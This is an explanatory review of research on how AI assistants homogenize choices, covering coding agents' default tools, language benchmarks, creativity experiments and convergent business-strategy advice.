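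Users can probably avoid a uniform look more easily than a uniform choice of database. A website owner can see that the site resembles a competitor's and ask for a different design without knowing anything about programming. Familiar buttons may also help when visitors mainly want to find and fill in a form.

### Whether common tools work better with AI

A common default could also be the best choice for someone who works with AI, if AI makes fewer mistakes with common tools. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested this with 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Five models attempted every problem in nine programming languages, and LeetCode's automatic checker graded the first try. The table shows the share of problems solved by three of the models, all now outdated. The popularity ranks come from the TIOBE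 index of June 2025.

| Language | Popularity rank | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 79.8% | 67.9% | 42.0% |
| C++ | 2 | 78.8% | 68.7% | 41.7% |
| C | 3 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| Java | 4 | 79.4% | 68.7% | 45.5% |
| JavaScript | 6 | 75.7% | 64.5% | 45.6% |
| Go | 7 | 76.8% | 50.2% | 39.2% |
| Rust | 13 | 71.2% | 51.8% | 24.1% |
| Erlang | 46 | 24.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
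| Racket | Not ranked | 20.8% | 17.1% | 2.0% |

The models did far worse in Erlang and Racket than in the other seven languages. Among those seven, popularity doesn't predict the results of the best model, DeepSeek-V3, well. It solved more problems in Go and Rust than in C, which ranks well above both in popularity. Gu and colleagues report an average gap of 44.8 points between popular and less popular languages for DeepSeek-V3, but their rates for the individual languages imply a gap of about 28 points, most of which comes from Erlang and Racket.

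In the rare languages, most failed programs didn't compile, meaning the computer couldn't translate them into a form it could run. A coding agent would see the error message and try again, so first attempts probably exaggerate the difference in what users end up with. But retrying takes extra work. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) found in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* that agents working in unfamiliar languages repeatedly wrote programs that didn't compile, and sometimes got around the problem by writing a first version in Python.

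Gu and colleagues did allow retries in a second experiment, on frameworks (code that provides an application's basic structure). They had AI coding tools build 17 applications, such as a library management system, with each of six combinations of frameworks. A person pasted any error messages back into the chat but gave no other help. Established combinations usually worked within one to three attempts, while newer ones often took more than five or never worked.

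Popularity doesn't fully explain this result either. One of the weaker combinations included FastAPI, though it had more GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) than Django, which worked well. Django is much older, so the models' training data may include many more years of code and discussion about it. Gu and colleagues also say that the models favored Python and JavaScript even for tasks suited to other languages. But they specified the technology in each prompt, so their experiment is better evidence of what the tools can do than of what the tools would choose.

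### The proposed feedback loop

Gu and colleagues call the pattern a Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. They propose that AI works better with popular tools, so developers who rely on AI adopt those tools more often. Those developers then publish more code that uses the tools, and later models train on that code and get even better with them.

A made-up example shows how quickly this could change what people use. Suppose two frameworks start with 60% and 40% of new projects, and AI succeeds 80% of the time with the first and 60% with the second. If each framework's next share is proportional to its current share times its success rate, the leader's share rises to 48 / (48 + 24), or 67%, after one round, 73% after two and 78% after three. If AI succeeded equally often with both, the shares would stay at 60% and 40%. The loop therefore depends on a lasting gap in how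 well AI works with each tool, and on developers responding to that gap.

The gap may be shrinking for moderately popular tools. GPT-4o-mini solved 57% as many problems in Rust as in Python, while DeepSeek-V3, which did much better overall, solved 89% as many. But newer models still show a gap. The Tech Panda reports that five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, had success rates 10 to 19 percentage points higher on database problems in MySQL's dialect of SQL than in Oracle's.

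Another benchmark, Tencent's AutoCodeBench, gives a very different ranking of languages. It has 3,920 problems in 20 languages. Davenport (2026) reports in *Why Elixir Is the Best Language for LLMs* that for 97.5% of the problems in Elixir, a fairly rare language, at least one of more than 30 models found a solution. The figure was 88.3% for Racket and 63.3% for Python, the lowest of all. Davenport makes a coding tool for Elixir and, more importantly, each language has its own set of about 196 problems, so the Python ones may just be harder. Gu and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect because they used the same problems for every language. Still, Racket's score shows that AI can write working code in a rare language.

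Evidence on whether developers respond to such gaps is thinner. Gu and colleagues measured how well AI worked with different tools, but they did not observe adoption, and they say it is still unclear how to separate AI's influence from the older advantages of popular tools. In *AI Convenience Loops Are Reshaping Language Choice*, robbyb910 attributes TypeScript's growth to a similar loop. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with extra checks, had 66% more contributors on GitHub in August 2025 than a year earlier and became the site's most used language. Even if AI caused this growth, it put a new language in first place, so it does not clearly show AI reinforcing the lead of the most popular tools.

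In *Fast and Hard Code* (2026), Armin Ronacher, the programmer who created Flask, expects almost the opposite of the loop. He writes that developers can now have an agent work in a language they haven't learned, or rewrite a program in another one, so they can choose a language more freely. He thinks marketing now has more influence on that choice. This is one programmer's observation, but it suggests an effect that tests of AI's success rates don't measure. AI can be somewhat worse in a rare language than in Python and still make that language much easier to use than before.

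### When the common choice is the right one

Teams have good reasons to pick widely used libraries. These tend to have active maintainers, and Twist and colleagues note that relying on them often makes the AI's code more reliable and easier to combine with other software. How well AI can use a technology may now be a further reason. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, point out that most methods for selecting technology overlook this and consider only the technology itself. It should matter to a company that expects an agent to write most of its code.

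How much a company should care depends on the size of the gap. With DeepSeek-V3, writing in Rust instead of Python lowered the success rate on first attempts by about 9 points, which seems acceptable for a trading system that needs Rust's speed. Choosing Racket lowered it by 59 points, which only a very strong reason could justify. A common tool can give each company a real advantage even if that advantage exists only because so many others chose the tool first.

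One practical test of a default is whether it changes when the requirements do. Claude Code's choice of testing tool passes because it follows the project's language. Choosing Python for a fast trading platform fails, especially when the same models recommend other languages if asked. Many cases fall in between because the prompt omits the deciding fact. Stripe may suit most companies that want to take payments online, but it doesn't serve businesses in every country, and a user who writes only "add payments" hasn't told the assistant where the company is.

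The harm a poor default does also depends on how easily the user can replace it. Fable 5 put some of its homemade caches behind a small interface, so that a developer could later switch to Redis without rewriting the rest of the program. For a young company with a single server, that may well be better than installing Redis at the start. A default is harder to change once other parts of the program depend on it, and users who let the agent decide may not know which of its choices will be hard to change.

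## Experiments in which people develop ideas and designs with AI

A coding agent's default choice goes into the software unless someone objects, but people who develop ideas with AI usually read a suggestion before deciding what to do with it. This gives them a chance to restore some of the variety the model left out. To see how much they restore, researchers give AI to some people but not others and compare what the two groups produce.

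Most of this work builds on Doshi and Hauser's (2024) experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Of these, 95 worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for an idea did. They couldn't copy and paste the ideas, so they had to write the stories themselves.

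Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI. Writers who could get five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those who worked alone. Usefulness meant roughly how suitable the story was for its readers and for publication. The gains were 5.4% and 3.7% for writers who could get one idea. Most of the benefit went to writers who had done badly on a creativity test beforehand. Those who did best on the test wrote equally good stories with or without AI.

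The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used an embedding model to score, from 0 to 100, how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. The score rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 with up to five. Among people writing alone, the most and least typical stories were 8.1 points apart, so the shift was about a tenth of that gap. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 4 points closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that the writers had partly anchored on those ideas.

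Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories. The raters could hardly have noticed the narrower range, since each read only six stories.

The experiment gave AI users little room to differ, because every request on a given topic used the same wording and writers couldn't reply to the model or ask for changes. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) criticizes much of the evidence on homogenization for this reason. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), which extended the story experiment, suggests that the convergence may come from giving everyone the same setup. But Doshi and Hauser also prevented writers from pasting the AI's text straight into their work, which real users can do.

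### Better ideas, but fewer different ones

The same pattern appeared in data that Lee and Chung had collected to measure the benefits of ChatGPT. They had asked people to do small creative tasks, such as choosing a gift or finding a new use for a household item, with ChatGPT, with a web search or on their own. Each person submitted one idea, and outside judges rated the ideas from ChatGPT users as more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the analysis in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"* and got the same main results, with ChatGPT users ahead by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

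In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) measured how much these ideas differed from one another. One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own Mack Institute, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas. Nine people, working separately, named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle." The ideas from people without AI were all different.

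The toy task is an extreme case. Over five experiments, Meincke and colleagues made 45 statistical comparisons and found significantly less diversity with ChatGPT in 37. One experiment showed no clear drop. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the researchers suggested that its task was so narrow that ideas had little room to differ even without ChatGPT. They also noticed that participants typed similar prompts. Someone who has to invent a toy from a brick and a fan will probably paste in the instructions, so part of the overlap may come from the users.

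A study can find both better ratings and less variety because the judges rated each idea separately. Suppose five people working alone invent five different toys, with ratings of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. With ChatGPT, all five submit versions of the same toy, and each version gets a 7. The average rating rises from 6 to 7, and three of the five people get a higher rating than they did alone. But there is now one toy instead of five, and a company looking for the best idea no longer has the toy rated 9.

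In practice, AI ideas seem to rank among the best more often than in this example. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared GPT-4's ideas for products under $50 for college students with human ideas from a product design course, such as a dress shoe with a heel that folds down for walking. They measured quality by asking potential customers whether they would buy each product. AI ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to be among the best 10%.

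Better sales pitches don't explain this result, because customers' interest in buying hardly changed when the researchers had AI rewrite the human ideas in its own style. Customers found the AI ideas only slightly less novel than the human ones, but as a set the AI ideas were much more alike. Newer models' ideas were more varied than older models' but still less varied than people's.

A lead in the top 10% doesn't guarantee more distinct good ideas, because several of those top ideas may be variants of one. This hardly matters to a firm that will launch a single product, but it matters more if a hundred firms ask the same model and each launches its best suggestion. The study compared the AI's ideas with people's ideas and had no group that used AI as a helper, so it is most informative about users who take the AI's suggestions largely unchanged.

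### Designers who stay close to an example

Designers converged on examples long before AI, an effect researchers call design fixation. In an experiment by Jansson and Smith, people who saw a sample solution produced designs more like it than people who saw none did.

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested whether an image generator makes people more or less likely to stick to an example they have seen. They showed 60 people the same example of a chatbot's avatar, then gave them 20 minutes to sketch as many avatar ideas as possible. One group had no further help, one could search Google Images, and one could use Midjourney, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The fixation score was the share of the example's 14 main features that reappeared in a sketch.

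The Midjourney group had higher fixation scores than either of the other groups. It also produced fewer, less varied and less original sketches than the group without help. The time it takes to write prompts and wait for pictures could explain some of the drop in quantity, but the fixation is harder to explain that way. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues think people became fixated both when they wrote their prompts and when they responded to the pictures. Some participants moved away from the original example but then fixated on the AI's output.

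Fixation can cause homogenization, but it doesn't always. If each designer fixates on a different picture, each person's range of ideas shrinks but the group's may not. In this experiment, everyone saw the same example, so copying its features also made their designs more similar. The originality score reflects this similarity because it measured how rarely other participants drew the same type of avatar.

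*Echoes in AI* (2025) describes research in which each person's ideas were as varied with a language model as without one, but the group's ideas as a whole were significantly less varied. A user in that situation has no way to notice the group's loss of variety. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of creativity research, cautions that nobody has shown that a single anchoring mechanism links fixation in individuals to the loss of diversity in groups.

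The May 2023 version of Midjourney is now old, and designing an avatar depends more on taste than on engineering. A bridge or a pump has to meet requirements that would narrow everyone's options, with or without AI.

### The average across nineteen studies

The results of a single experiment depend a lot on the task, so an average over many experiments is more informative. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who worked without it. The studies provided 61 estimates of the effect, often several per study, and the analysis used a three-level model to account for this.

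An analysis of 19 studies found a small but statistically significant homogenization effect. The effect held up under different versions of the analysis, and publication bias didn't explain it. A conference paper on the same studies, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow bell curves, a random score from the AI users would be higher than a random score from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

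*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes how De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies into open-ended exercises (such as listing uses for a paperclip), idea generation for a defined problem (such as improving public transport), writing, and visual art. The effect was strongest for defined problems, and they found no strong evidence of differences among the other three.

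This matters for practical advice because most people who ask an AI how to do something have a defined problem. Dolan suggests that users rely more on the AI's suggestions when a task demands a specific solution. But a constraint can also be so tight that AI makes little difference, as in the experiment where Meincke and colleagues found no clear drop. The effect may therefore be largest for problems that have many workable solutions but an obvious first one.

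The analysis covers mostly text-based tools, and few of its studies took place outside a laboratory. Those few also showed a small but significant loss of diversity.

### What a small effect means for a large population

An effect measured in standard deviations doesn't translate directly into how many people choose the same thing, but a hypothetical example can illustrate the scale. Suppose ten approaches to a problem are equally common, so two people have a 10% chance of choosing the same one, and AI raises that chance to 13%. Among five colleagues, who form ten pairs, the expected number of matching pairs rises from 1 to 1.3, which none of them would notice. Among a thousand people, who form 499,500 pairs, it rises by about 15,000.

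The effective number of approaches falls from 10 to 7.7 whether the group has five people or a million. In a larger group, chance differences between people average out, but a push in the same direction does not.

A shift of only three percentage points can also reflect a large change in the leading approach's share. If one approach gained users equally from the other nine, its share would have to rise from 10% to 26% to produce that shift. In a population of a million, 160,000 more people would then depend on that approach.

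These figures are based on the assumption that everybody uses AI. The experiments in the meta-analysis also compare groups of AI users with groups of non-users, but most real populations include both.

### How variety changes as more people use AI

Nguyen and colleagues applied their formula for partial adoption, described earlier, to the work of more than 2,000 online participants. Half of the tasks were to write a short story, and the other half were to give an original scientific explanation for something odd, such as stars disappearing from the sky one by one. People working alone suggested that the sky is an illusion and its artist is erasing the stars, that a huge cloud is moving past, or that aliens are draining the stars' energy. Three sample answers from the AI all involved a sheet or wave of dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

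The researchers collected about 50 answers per task for each way of dividing the work between the person and the AI. They mixed answers from AI users and non-users in different proportions to simulate adoption from 0 to 100%. When users copied the AI's answer or shared the drafting and editing with it, ratings generally rose and diversity generally fell as adoption increased. Copying produced the largest quality gains and time savings, but also the largest loss of diversity.

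The loss of variety was much smaller when the AI supplied only ideas and people wrote the final version themselves. At full adoption, explanations were then slightly more varied than without AI, and stories slightly less varied. The result for stories fits Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which people also took only ideas from the AI. But the ideas in the newer study were phrases of three to five words, which left more to the user than the three-sentence plots in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

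Two more experiments suggest that variety depends on whether the person or the AI does the main work. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), essays and stories were less varied when ChatGPT produced the content than when people wrote alone or led the writing. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) found no significant increase in genre similarity when people took part in ideation and outlining, although genre is a coarse measure.

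Mixing answers by computer assumes that people who choose to use AI resemble those who don't. To test this assumption, Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller study in which people could accept or decline GPT-5.4's help with the scientific explanations. Each of three groups of 50 people got a different offer. In the table, 1 is the result when nobody uses AI.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time spent |
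|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas only | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The diversity figures were within 0.03 of what mixing predicted, so the simulated adoption seems sound for this purpose. Quality was lower than predicted in all three groups, possibly because people who accepted help differed from those who declined it. More people accepted ideas than finished answers, but with 50 people per group, the difference could be due to chance.

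Diversity fell by 16% when half the people copied, but it would fall much further as adoption rose from 50% to 100%. In a related test on two of the tasks, copied answers were only a third as diverse as human ones. If a user and a non-user differ about as much as two non-users do, the formula gives a diversity of 0.83 at 50% adoption, close to what the researchers observed. It gives 0.46 at 90% and 0.33 at 100%.

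Three people who didn't know where these answers came from also sorted them by hand. On average, they found 7.5 different explanations in 20 human answers, 1.8 in 20 copied AI answers, and 7.7 in 20 answers people had written from the AI's ideas. So the vector scores reflect a difference in content.

Results were more encouraging for mixed groups in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), an experiment in which people and AI models built on each other's stories over many rounds. AI-only networks started with the most diverse stories and then lost diversity. Mixed networks started lower but ended with the highest diversity. People and models apparently contributed different things, and the effect lasted as long as both took part.

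These tasks separate the steps more clearly than ordinary use, where someone may chat with the AI, take a paragraph and rewrite half of it. A coding agent that chooses and installs a database is closest to the copying condition, at least for users who don't review the choice.

### After people stop using AI

If people learn from the AI's suggestions, their ideas could remain similar even when they work without it. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students for a week and tested them again after a month. Every day of the first week, the students listed uses for an everyday object and proposed features for a product, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. About half used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, and nobody used it on days 1, 7 or 30. The table shows the average similarity between answers to the object task.

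| Day | Students who never used ChatGPT | Students who used it on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The students' creativity scores rose while they used ChatGPT and mostly returned to the other group's level afterward. The gap in similarity between the groups also shrank, from 0.13 during use to 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30. On average, some homogenization persisted, as Liu and colleagues conclude, but most of it disappeared once the students stopped using ChatGPT.

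For the product task, which is closer to real advice, the gap shrank from about 0.11 during ChatGPT use to 0.02 on day 7. The researchers didn't repeat this task on day 30, so the result after a month depends on a single exercise, finding uses for a sponge. The 31 students in the ChatGPT group form 465 pairs, but one student with unusual answers affects 30 of them, so a gap of 0.06 is less certain than it would be with 465 independent comparisons. The scores also compare students' answers with each other, not with ChatGPT's, so they don't establish that the later answers were "AI-like," as Liu and colleagues describe them.

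The meta-analysis also found signs that the effect carries over to later tasks. Only a few of its studies tested this, and Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer consider the evidence preliminary.

### College essays before and after ChatGPT

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants to selective colleges from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. These applicants have more at stake than laboratory participants and more reason to stand out. They also write about their own lives, which should keep their essays different from one another.

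The essays became more varied in wording but less varied in ideas. Sentences within an essay were closer in meaning than before, and so were the essays of different applicants. For instance, two applicants could both write about recovering from a sports injury but share few phrases. Moon and colleagues found that varied words and varied ideas tend to go together in human writing, while this link is weaker or reversed in AI writing.

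Anyone who judges variety by wording could therefore miss the convergence or even see divergence. People and AI models rated the later essays as more creative, and the essays' more varied wording explained the higher ratings even when the raters looked at many essays together. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic measure. A count of distinct word pairs agreed poorly with the hand-sorted explanations (a rank correlation of 0.39), while their vector measure agreed well (0.92).

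A comparison over time can't by itself show that ChatGPT caused the change. The US Supreme Court also ended race-conscious admissions in June 2023, which may have changed how applicants wrote about their backgrounds. The ruling could have contributed to the trends, since Moon and colleagues found the strongest ones among minoritized applicants. To test the cause, they ran three controlled experiments, with some participants drawn from the same pool of applicants. In these experiments, AI use produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas.

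AI can therefore cause this pattern, but it is less clear how much of the change in real essays it caused. In a survey reported by Education Week (2024), about a third of applicants in the 2023–24 season said they had used AI for their essays, and about 6% said they had relied on it for the final draft. If a third of applicants used AI, both essays in a random pair would involve it only 11% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues' formula would predict a modest effect at that level. Either the effect on each user was large, or more applicants used AI than admitted it, or something else contributed. With so many essays, even a tiny shift would be statistically detectable.

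Applicants had other sources of standard advice. Education Week reports that nearly a quarter of the students admitted to Harvard's class of 2027 had paid a private admissions consultant. Essays from before ChatGPT already reflect some of that coaching, so the comparison measures change from a baseline that includes it.

A field study of visual art, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, found that after the free model Stable Diffusion came out, creators who adopted image generators contributed more novel ideas than those who didn't. This doesn't have to contradict the essay results, because a population can gain rare new ideas while most of its work becomes more alike. The adopters also chose to use AI and may have been more inventive than the others to begin with.

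## Business and organizational advice

The value of a business strategy depends partly on how many competitors choose it. Suppose nine firms compete in a town where customers spend $9 million a year on premium furniture and $4.5 million on cheap furniture. If six firms sell premium furniture and three sell cheap, each takes in $1.5 million. If all nine follow an AI advisor's recommendation to sell premium, each takes in $1 million and nobody serves the cheap market. The advice is sensible for each firm because premium is the larger market, but it works only if some of the others sell cheap furniture.

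*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) contrasts language models' pull toward the average with a firm's need for a strategy that its competitors aren't using. Convergence matters most for choices that set a firm apart, such as its products, prices and customers. Much organizational advice concerns routine matters, such as checking invoices, where firms lose nothing by adopting the same sound procedure.

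### Tests with strategic dilemmas

*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a test led by Esade Business School in Barcelona that ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model had to choose between two options, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to automate workers' jobs or to augment them. The researchers reasoned that advice based on a company's details would vary from case to case, but the seven models usually clustered on the same side. In many cases, they kept the same preference when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons.

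The researchers call this "trendslop" and attribute it to the connotations words pick up in training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. But the preference often survived rewording, so a few loaded words may not fully explain it.

It is also unclear how much worse the models are than the people they might replace. The researchers compare them to a new MBA graduate or junior consultant who repeats what is popular, and a group of junior consultants might also favor long-term growth and augmentation. Forcing the models to choose can make their advice look more one-sided than it would be in practice. ChatGPT sometimes declined to choose and recommended both options.

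In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested more closely how far added context changes the answer. Park, of the Bank for International Settlements, wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two options. One option (the "cautious" option in the table) put safety, honesty, privacy or a similar concern first, and the other favored profit or efficiency. In one dilemma, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and it can either keep producing and monitor the problem or halt production until it finds the source.

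Park collected 50 answers per dilemma from each model, then repeated the questions with one kind of pressure added: demands from shareholders, threats from competitors, or a crisis that would probably bankrupt the company within months. The last column covers only dilemmas where most of the model's original answers were cautious, and shows how often the added pressure shifted the majority to the other option.

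| Model | Dilemmas with at least half of answers cautious | Cautious share of all answers | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before tuning | 10 of 20 | 49% | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after tuning | 19 of 20 | 89% | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 100% | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 1 of 60 |

Park concludes that tuning both creates a default recommendation and makes it hard to reverse. The first claim seems better supported than the second. The untuned Llama model split its choices almost evenly on most dilemmas. Even in the ten where it leaned toward caution, it chose the cautious option only 58% of the time on average, and this fell to 43% under pressure. A small model that barely understood the questions could produce the same numbers, so its "reversals" may not reflect sensitivity to context.

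Without context, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical advice in all 1,000 responses each. With context, GPT-5 mini changed its recommendation in a quarter of cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did. In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini changed its recommendation in seven of nine cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. Repeating the questions without context would not have revealed this difference.

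Neither model ever changed its position on physical safety or honesty. Few people would want them to, since varied advice about contaminated food isn't a benefit. Park's results therefore show how consistent tuning can make a recommendation, but not how consistent it makes advice about ordinary commercial choices like pricing.

*Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models asked to choose between options with given probabilities consistently picked whichever was marginally more likely. An AI advisor that treats strategies the same way could turn a slight lean into nearly unanimous advice. If it judges one strategy right for 51% of firms like the user's, it may recommend that strategy to all of them. For a single firm with no more information to offer, that recommendation is still the best guess.

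An AI's conventional recommendation is a poor choice when a competitor can anticipate it. *Failure to Mix* gives the example of an established company that tries to match a newcomer's choice of product to drive the newcomer out of business. The newcomer needs to be hard to predict, but its rival may be able to get the same recommendation by asking the same AI.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for open-ended recommendations in several domains repeatedly ranked AI first. This advice may be sound for many of the people who get it, but if all of them follow it, they will crowd into the same field.

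### When models run a simulated company

A two-option dilemma leaves out most of what managers deal with, including delayed results and the need to adjust a plan. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 models play Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player divides a research budget over eight simulated years between an established technology, which initially brings in about 80% of revenue, and an emerging one.

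Allen and McDonald first changed the names of the company and its technologies because many models already knew the exercise. When they asked six models how to win the exercise under its real name, four gave detailed descriptions that matched public teaching materials. This is a small example of how a model that recognizes an exercise can give everyone the standard solution.

Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the average score of 249 MBA students. Leading models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. The later models tended to earn good profits from the established technology but neglect the emerging one. In one run, GPT-5 paused all research on the new technology because of its long lead times. The students are an imperfect comparison because their course had covered the trade-off between the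 two technologies.

Allen and McDonald then told the models to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better, while models like o3-mini did much worse because they overcommitted to the new technology and lost money on the core business. So a user who knows about a model's tendency can't always correct it with a single instruction.

This preference is nearly the opposite of the one in the Esade test, where the models favored long-term thinking. Both tests included GPT-5. The coding models described earlier recommended some languages but wrote programs in others, and an AI may similarly favor different strategies when a company asks it for advice than when the company lets it set the budget. The two tests differ in many other ways, though, and all of these models are about a year old or older.

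In other simulations, models disagreed more. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same 13 scenarios, in which a chief executive receives conflicting advice from four senior managers and has to move money between business units. One company had a fast-growing unit but only 8.2 months of cash left, and the models moved between 6% and 21% of its capital. At another company, a favored unit had just lost 35% of its potential market, and the models moved between 3% and 22%. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved the largest share at the first company and the smallest at the second.

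Companies that used these five models would therefore have received quite different advice. But Dai and colleagues ran each model only once per scenario, so some of the variation could be due to chance. The models were also small or already old. They shared a tendency to produce plans that weren't bold enough by the benchmark's own rules. This was the most frequent fault, affecting 21 of the 65 plans.

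In *Business Arena* (2026), 15 models each ran a business in the same simulated marketplace, starting with $80,000. Their average final worth over ten runs ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and about half of all runs lost money. This range isn't direct evidence that the models used different strategies, since some could have executed the same strategy better than others. But the test also included several strategies modeled on those of real sellers, and these did well and beat most of the models. In a market like this, agreeing on one strategy would mean giving up others that work.

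### Consultants and crowds

In the best-known experiment with business professionals, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Among the consultants given tasks about developing a new shoe, those with GPT-4 produced work that was rated more than 40% higher in quality than the work of those without it, but their ideas were more alike.

Other consultants advised a company using figures and interview notes, a task the researchers picked because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that those who adopted the AI's recommendations blindly did worse than those who evaluated them critically. Consultants who all trust the same model can therefore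 converge on a bad recommendation as well as a good one.

However, the consultants on each task all worked on the same fictional company. Real clients have different products, finances and problems, and some of that variety would carry over into the advice even if every consultant used the same model.

A separate 2024 study by Boussioux, Lane and others compared a human crowd with a single person working with AI. Both proposed business ideas for the circular economy, such as ways to reuse waste. Boussioux and co-writers report in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that the ideas from the person with AI often got higher ratings for overall quality, strategic viability, and financial and environmental value. The crowd's ideas were more novel and covered a broader range. One proposal was for interlocking, Lego-like bricks made from foundry dust and waste plastic.

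This comparison is between many people and one person, so it doesn't measure how similar a crowd's ideas would become if everyone in it used AI. It is closer to a company's choice between holding an open contest for ideas and asking one employee with a chatbot. The employee would probably produce better ideas on average, but fewer unusual ones.

The person using AI could close the gap in novelty by telling the model, after each idea, to address a different problem and propose a different solution. This works because one person can see all the earlier ideas. Competing companies can't ask a model to avoid what it has told the others.

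The danger may be smaller when a company only asks AI to choose among the company's own ideas. In a cartoon-caption experiment described in the same article, using AI to select captions preserved their variety, while using AI to generate captions reduced it. People had written different captions, so even an AI that consistently favored one kind had different options to choose from. Competitors all choosing between automating and augmenting don't have this protection, because their options are the same.

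Companies also have a reason to accept an AI's suggestions when those suggestions are good. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) used data from a startup accelerator and a startup competition, and found that models could already generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. But it argues that AI's effect on a firm's performance will depend on competition, since rivals can use the same models.

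Evidence that AI improves people's strategic judgment is weaker. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people evaluated startups with or without a language model. According to an Academy of Management summary, those with AI considered more factors but felt more overloaded, and they predicted outcomes no better than those without it. As with the programmers who try more libraries, we can't tell from this whether the group's conclusions became more or less alike.

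### From similar advice to similar organizations

Organizations copied one another long before AI advice was available. In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become more alike under three kinds of pressure. Governments and powerful partners impose similar rules, managers with similar training bring similar ideas, and organizations that are unsure what to do imitate others that seem successful. DiMaggio and Powell noted that large organizations chose among a small set of consulting firms, which spread a few organizational models widely.

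AI advice could strengthen this imitation, because managers mostly ask for advice when they are unsure, and AI answers tend to reflect common practice. Managers may also be less aware that they are imitating others. Someone who copies a rival knows where the idea came from, but the Esade researchers warn that AI advice can sound highly tailored while steering users toward the same few trends. A large company that replaces its consultants with a chatbot, however, may be exchanging one source of standard advice for another, so the bigger change could come in small firms that could never afford a consultant.

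Researchers have started to apply DiMaggio and Powell's theory to the models. *AI-Driven Analyses of Entrepreneurship Research Methods and Institutional Pressures*, an announcement from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes a project that tests whether ChatGPT, Claude and other models comply with or resist the theory's three pressures. Dai and colleagues cite related work by Stoeber and others, which found that models tend toward strategic conformity. But organizations that use a conforming model won't necessarily conform as a result.

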